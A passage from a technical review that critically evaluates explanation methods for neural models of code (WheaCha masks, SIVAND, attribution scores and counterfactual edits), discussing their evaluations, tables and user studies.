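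The necessity test is weaker evidence if the model changes its prediction easily. In an example from earlier work by Wang and Christodorescu, code2vec correctly predicted the name `factorial` for a function that returned `n * f(n-1)`. When the function returned `f(n-1) * n` instead, none of the model's top five predictions was close. Removing almost any piece of code might change the prediction of such a fragile model, and the piece would then pass as necessary. One could check this by removing other code of the same size from the same program. If that changes the prediction nearly as often, the necessity of the mask means little.

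### Predictions without a mask

Wang and colleagues offer a proof that every prediction has wheat. The entire method body is a constituent of the program and is sufficient, and they also take it to be necessary. A program has only finitely many subsets, so there must be a shortest one among those that meet these three conditions.

The proof fails because the body is not always necessary. Removing it leaves an empty method, for which the model still predicts a name. If that name is `init`, then the body of a method the model names `init` is not necessary. A smaller part may still be both sufficient and necessary, because predictions aren't always monotone, but the proof doesn't guarantee that one exists. For a model that always predicts `init`, no part of any program is necessary, so no wheat exists.

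A vulnerability detector will probably label an empty function "safe", so many of its "safe" predictions may have no mask. That would be the right result if the detector found nothing suspicious, since no particular code is then responsible for the prediction. But a developer who wants to know why the detector missed a bug would get no explanation.

### Alternatives look like joint causes

Suppose a C function calls both `gets` and `strcpy`, which can each write past the end of a buffer. One detector flags the function if it contains either call, and another only if it contains both. The table compares what different methods would report if the two calls were the only relevant parts of the function.

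| | Either call is enough | Both calls are required |
|---|---|---|
| WheaCha's mask | both calls | both calls |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Mask from SIVAND's search | one of the calls | both calls |
| Effect of removing one call | still flagged | no longer flagged |

For each detector, the only subset that is both sufficient and necessary is the two calls together, so the masks are identical. The Shapley values are identical too. If a developer replaces `strcpy` with a safer function, the second detector will stop flagging the program but the first will not, and neither the masks nor the Shapley values show this difference. Two more runs of the model, each with a different call removed, would reveal it.

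With more complicated alternatives, a mask can contain one complete reason for the prediction and half of another. Suppose a model predicts `addItem` if it sees `items` and `add` together, or `log` and `"Add item"` together, and the program contains all four tokens. The pair `items add` is sufficient but not necessary, because the other pair preserves the prediction when `items add` is removed. One shortest mask that is both sufficient and necessary is `items add log`, since removing it leaves only `"Add item"`, which is not enough for the prediction. Leaving out any one of the four tokens gives a mask of this length, so the one the reader sees depends on the order of the search.

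If the prediction is monotone, a set of tokens is necessary exactly when it contains at least one token from every sufficient subset. WheaCha's mask is therefore one sufficient subset plus enough tokens to include at least one from each of the others. The mask is the model's reason for a prediction if there is only one, but if there are several, listing the sufficient subsets separately would be more informative, though slower to compute.

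### The retraining test

The sufficiency test runs the model on fragments such as `mItems.add();`, which are out of distribution for a model trained on complete methods. To check whether this affects the masks, Wang and colleagues added fragments to the training data, retrained the models and compared the new masks with the old ones.

The researchers recruited 458 students and 84 professional developers to judge the fragments. Two people saw each fragment with the method name from its source program, and the researchers accepted the name only if both agreed it fitted. For every accepted fragment, they also added a rejected one under a new name absent from the original training set. The table shows the share of programs whose masks stayed exactly the same and the share whose masks changed entirely. In the remaining programs, the two masks came from the same piece of code but differed in detail.

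| Model and data | WheaCha: same | WheaCha: entirely different | SIVAND: same | SIVAND: entirely different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec, Java-small | 92.5% | 3.9% | 46.2% | 29.9% |
| code2vec, Java-med | 96.8% | 0.8% | 37.8% | 31.4% |
| seq-GNN, Java-small | 94.8% | 3.1% | 44.9% | 22.6% |
| seq-GNN, Java-med | 97.3% | 1.0% | 41.2% | 29.3% |
| GGNN, C# programs | 93.9% | 1.8% | 38.4% | 35.2% |
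| CodeBERT, CodeSearchNet | 96.5% | 1.3% | 41.9% | 21.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs do not undermine WheaCha but are a fundamental flaw of SIVAND. Their claim about WheaCha is plausible. They suggest that these models learn only small local patterns even from whole programs, so a short fragment differs less from what the models learned than a person would expect.

However, the test favours WheaCha because the added fragments resembled the code that Mutate produces. If a model trains on `mItems.add();` with the label `addItem`, then `mItems.add();` is, unsurprisingly, still sufficient afterwards. Wang and colleagues argue that the fragments also resemble those that SIVAND tries, but they derived the fragments from WheaCha's masks.

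The claim about SIVAND needs a control, missing from the comparison, in which the models are retrained on the original data. Neural networks start training from random weights, so two models trained on the same data can differ slightly. SIVAND stops at the first mask from which it can't delete another token, and a small change in the model can lead its search to a different mask. WheaCha looks for the shortest mask, and usually far fewer masks qualify. SIVAND's masks might therefore have changed just as much in the control. The results show that SIVAND's masks are unstable, which is a good reason not to rely on a single one, but they don't show that unfamiliar inputs are the cause.

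In the few cases where the mask became entirely different, Wang and colleagues found that the new mask had already been sufficient and necessary for the original model, and had been rejected only because it was longer. So a program can contain several selections of code that all pass the first three conditions, and WheaCha shows the shortest. A shorter mask is easier to read, but its length isn't evidence that the model relied on it more than on the others.

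### Do attribution scores find the same tokens?

Wang and colleagues also tested whether three common scores, integrated gradients, SHAP and attention, would identify the wheat. They ranked each program's input features by each score, kept a certain percentage from the top, and counted the programs in which the kept features included every wheat token.

| Model | Integrated gradients: top 10% | top 90% | SHAP: top 10% | top 90% | Attention: top 10% | top 90% |
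|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 8.2% | 27.9% | 4.4% | 55.2% | 52.5% | 69.2% |
| seq-GNN | 1.7% | 25.5% | 6.1% | 60.6% | 41.4% | 60.1% |
| GGNN | 2.0% | 23.2% | 4.7% | 65.2% | 38.2% | 61.2% |
| CodeBERT | 6.2% | 29.5% | 6.2% | 73.6% | 42.0% | 63.1% |

They conclude that none of the three finds the wheat well, and that attention does best for selections of up to 70%. The criterion is very strict, since a selection that contains seven of eight tokens counts as a complete failure. The comparison also treats the wheat as the correct answer, but a token outside the mask may contribute more than one inside it, and a score that measures contribution would then correctly rank it higher.

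Even so, integrated gradients scored strangely low. A random selection of 90% of the tokens would contain all of an eight-token mask with a probability of about $0.9^8 = 0.43$, but integrated gradients reached only 23 to 30%. An uninformative ranking would do about as well as chance, so something must have pushed mask tokens to the very bottom.

One possible cause is how Wang and colleagues treated negative scores when they selected the highest-scoring features. If they ranked negative scores below zero, a token that strongly lowered the prediction's score would come last, behind tokens with no effect. If they ranked by absolute value, the brackets and semicolons that the mask needs only to be valid Java might come last. In either case, the result is weak evidence that integrated gradients misses the important names.

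The high figures for attention are puzzling too. An eight-token mask can fit into the top 10% of tokens only if the program has at least 80 tokens, and half of the methods in the exhaustive check had no more than five or six statements. For code2vec, this may be because its attention weights belong to paths through the syntax tree rather than to tokens. If the researchers kept the top 10% of paths, these could easily contain far more than 10% of the tokens. This would not explain the result for CodeBERT, which takes tokens as input.

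It's also unclear which programs the table describes. According to the preprint, the comparison uses the 79,208 programs from the exhaustive check. But the counts for that check add up to 79,208 across code2vec, code2seq, seq-GNN and a fourth model, the extreme summarizer. The comparison lists GGNN and CodeBERT in place of two of these models. Either at least those two rows come from other programs, or one of the tables has the wrong labels.

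Rabin and colleagues had a lower opinion of attention. In discussing the `onCreate` example, they write that Code2Vec's attention correlates only poorly with the essential tokens. However, the overlaps they measured, 64% for Code2Vec and more for the other models, seem more favourable.

The two papers disagree less than it seems. Wang and colleagues consider three methods inadequate but rank attention the best of them, and Rabin and colleagues did not compare attention with the other two. The studies also used different masks and measures. SIVAND's masks for Code2Vec keep over a third of the program, and Rabin and colleagues counted how many tokens these masks shared with a selection of the most attended tokens of about the same size. If attention finds seven of eight tokens, their measure gives 88%, while Wang and colleagues' all-or-nothing measure gives zero. Neither study ran the models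 on the most attended tokens alone, which would have directly tested whether those tokens are sufficient.

### A study with 32 data scientists

Wang and colleagues also use the wheat to find which training examples led the model to its prediction. They compute the wheat of the new method and of the training methods with the same name, then show the five training methods whose wheat is most similar. For comparison, they select training methods by the similarity of the entire code.

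Thirty-two data scientists from a technology company each saw four new methods with the examples from either approach. They rated their agreement with five statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Chosen by wheat | Chosen by entire code |
|---|---|---|
| The examples have a similar structure | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| The explanations are accurate | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| The system helps users see how the model works | 3.9 | 1.8 |
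| I would feel comfortable using this model with the system | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| The system helps designers to debug the model | 3.6 | 1.5 |

The participants clearly preferred the examples chosen by wheat, but they could not know which training methods had shaped the model. To rate the second statement, they had to infer accuracy from similarity, so the score of 4.5 measures plausibility. A better test would remove the selected examples from the training data, retrain the model and check whether the prediction changes.

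The lowest score, for comfort, may be the most informative. In interviews, participants said that an accurate explanation doesn't help much if the model predicts from almost random bits of text, because they would still have to read the rest of the method to decide whether the prediction was right. They were criticizing the models rather than the masks, and explanations are meant to expose such weaknesses.

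The 2023 version of WheaCha describes a harder test, in which users had to identify faulty models, such as ones trained on mislabelled data. Users who saw the wheat were far more accurate than those who saw explanations from SIVAND, integrated gradients or SHAP. This is better evidence of usefulness, because each answer is right or wrong regardless of how convincing the explanation looks.

### Replacing code instead of removing it

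WheaCha leaves gaps or filler names in a program, whereas a counterfactual explanation shows a small, realistic edit that would have changed the prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Murali and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to generate such edits and reports trying it at Facebook on three models that review code changes. One predicts whether a change will slow a program down, another whether its test plan should include a screenshot, and the third whether it might spread untrusted data.

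The method hides a few tokens and uses a masked language model, trained to fill gaps in code, to generate likely replacements. It then runs the reviewing model on the edited code and reports the edit if the prediction changes. In one example, a programmer replaces a call to the fast function `genStoreHandle` with the slower `genHandle`, and the reviewing model predicts a slowdown. The explanation is that it would not have predicted one if the programmer had called `genSimple` instead. This helps the programmer find the relevant call in a change with a lot of other code.

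Cito and colleagues insist on natural replacements because an edit can also change the prediction by making the code unrealistic. If the edit turned the function's return value into `await 5`, which makes no sense there, the model might no longer predict a slowdown, and a programmer would then wrongly blame the return statement. Blacking out pixels causes the same problem in images. Using a language model to generate realistic replacements is a sensible way to address it.

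However, even a natural replacement can influence the prediction. The prediction may have changed because the model associates `genHandle` with slow code or `genSimple` with fast code. In the second case, the original call may not have caused the warning. If several different replacements for `genHandle` all remove the warning, the first explanation becomes much more likely.

The formal definition also requires the correct answer for the code to change along with the prediction. This requirement separates an explanation from an edit that merely fools the model, but it doesn't work for false alarms. If the model predicts a slowdown for a harmless change, a counterfactual would have to make the code slow while making the model predict that it is fast. Such an edit would not help explain the false alarm. In practice, the search can only check the model's prediction, because the correct answer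 isn't available to it.

Counterfactuals do distinguish the two detectors in the earlier example. The explanation has to replace both `gets` and `strcpy` if either call is enough for a warning, but only one of them if the detector requires both. A counterfactual doesn't show whether the replaced code would be sufficient by itself, so it complements WheaCha's mask.

The method makes its explanations easier to read by requiring edits to rename every occurrence of a name consistently, and by preferring edits that lie close together when there are several possible explanations. Both features came out of conversations with three engineers, who found widely spaced edits confusing. But a model may well depend on code in distant places, and preferring edits that are close together can hide this when another explanation is available.

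In the evaluation, three engineers and researchers at Facebook could tell correct warnings from false alarms in 86% of cases and found the explanations useful in 83%. With so few people, these figures are very uncertain. The 86% is hard to interpret on its own because an experienced engineer can often judge a code change without an explanation. For the sampled predictions, over 90% of the explanations agreed with the reasons that experts gave, which supports their plausibility but doesn't show that they are faithful to the model.

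Later work has studied how to find counterfactuals and how to train on them. *Characterizing Counterfactual Explanation Search* (Lutnik, 2024) compares exhaustive search with genetic search, greedy search and a search guided by integrated gradients. Lutnik reports that the limited accuracy of current models of code hampers the search. This is a problem for any explanation based on edits, since an inaccurate model's prediction may change for reasons that have little to do with the meaning of the edit.

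*VISION* (2025) uses counterfactuals to train a model instead of explaining it. It adds counterfactual programs written by a large language model to the training data of a graph neural network that detects vulnerabilities. If a safe and a vulnerable version of a function differ only in the flaw, the detector can't tell them apart by an unrelated call or variable name. *VISION* reports that explanations of the resulting detector tend to highlight more relevant code, and takes this as a sign that the detector relies less on misleading cues. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because highlights that look relevant mainly show that an explanation is plausible. Pairs that differ only in the flaw would also allow the more direct repair test described earlier, on functions the detector hasn't seen in training.
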